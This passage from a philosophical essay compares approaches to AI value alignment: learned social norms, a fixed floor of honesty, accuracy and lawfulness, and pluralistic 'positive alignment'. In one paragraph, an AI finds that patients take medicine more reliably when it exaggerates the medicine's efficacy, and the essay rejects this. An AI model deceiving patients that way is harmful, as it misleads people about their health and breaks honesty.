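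One of these ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies from place to place. For example, an assistant for comedy writers shouldn't talk like one in a customer-service department. Leibo and colleagues argue that an AI should learn such norms, and that aiming for a single set of values may do harm by letting one group impose its values on others.

Yudkowsky treats the existence of a common objective as an open question and wants the machine to stop if there isn't one, so they aren't entirely fair to him if they mean that he assumes one exists. But their approach assumes less about what people ultimately want, since Nora and Victor can follow the same rules for using a library without agreeing on anything deeper.

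It still depends on values, however. If everyone in Victor's town considers it appropriate to let foreigners drown, an AI that fits in will let them drown too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour, and they judge norms partly by whether they help people live together and flourish. To apply that test to Victor's town, we have to decide whether the foreigners have standing, that is, whether they are among the people who should be able to live together.

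Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite approach. They think human preferences often lead to corruption, polarisation and failed states, so an AI shouldn't simply adopt them, however diverse the people it represents. They propose a fixed floor of competence, which means the AI should solve the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, the AI can adapt to different cultures and legitimate differences in values.

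The AI may not trade these limits against its objective. If it discovers that patients take their medicine more reliably when it exaggerates how well the medicine works, it still has to tell them the truth, although it may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would. If a law requires it to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, it should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it is allowed to. If a law requires it to assert something false, it can't comply and still satisfy the floor, but it can decline to discuss the topic where the law allows.

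Kazeev and Phan openly assume more values than Yudkowsky does, but they use them to answer a smaller question. Their floor governs how an AI treats people and settles very little about what future humanity should want. If Nora asks for advice about school, the floor doesn't determine whether a good education is one that raises her income or one that makes her more independent. An AI could also meet the floor in a country with cruel laws, because Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as authorities applying rules predictably and impersonally, and treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

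Their justification also reintroduces idealisation. They say the floor reflects what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would like to deal with, even though the same people reward flattery in conversation. Like an idealising subjectivist, they put considered attitudes above immediate reactions. This is plausible for honesty, because most people probably wouldn't choose an adviser who lied to them. But if a group calmly preferred an AI that protected its sacred beliefs from criticism, Kazeev and Phan would have to defend accuracy on other grounds. They could appeal to their view that a society that ignores reality tends to fail, but that assumes avoiding such failure matters more than keeping the beliefs.

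Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human and ecological flourishing, not just avoid harm, but without imposing any particular ideal of a good life. What flourishing consists of may vary with culture, circumstances and a person's stage of development. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. This aim doesn't require people to reach the same values in the end, or even one person's values to stop changing.

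Individuals and communities would decide what their systems should pursue. Some people might want an AI that just follows instructions, while others might choose one that helps them live up to their long-term goals. If Nora asked for help eating the lunch she judges best, the AI would be guiding her with her consent. Laukkonen and colleagues would consider it an imposition if the AI's designers decided for her that she should eat salad.

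This approach leaves the content of a good life more open than the fixed floor does, but it takes a definite position on who should decide, giving great weight to people's authority over their own lives. Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity could in principle vote to restrict that authority. The approach also relies on people's actual choices where idealisation was supposed to help. The cult member would choose an AI that recommends only his leader's speeches, and would sincerely call this flourishing. If his community chose the system for him, his daughter might want a different one. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to keep the power to decide, but someone has to decide whose choice prevails when she asks the AI about life outside the cult.
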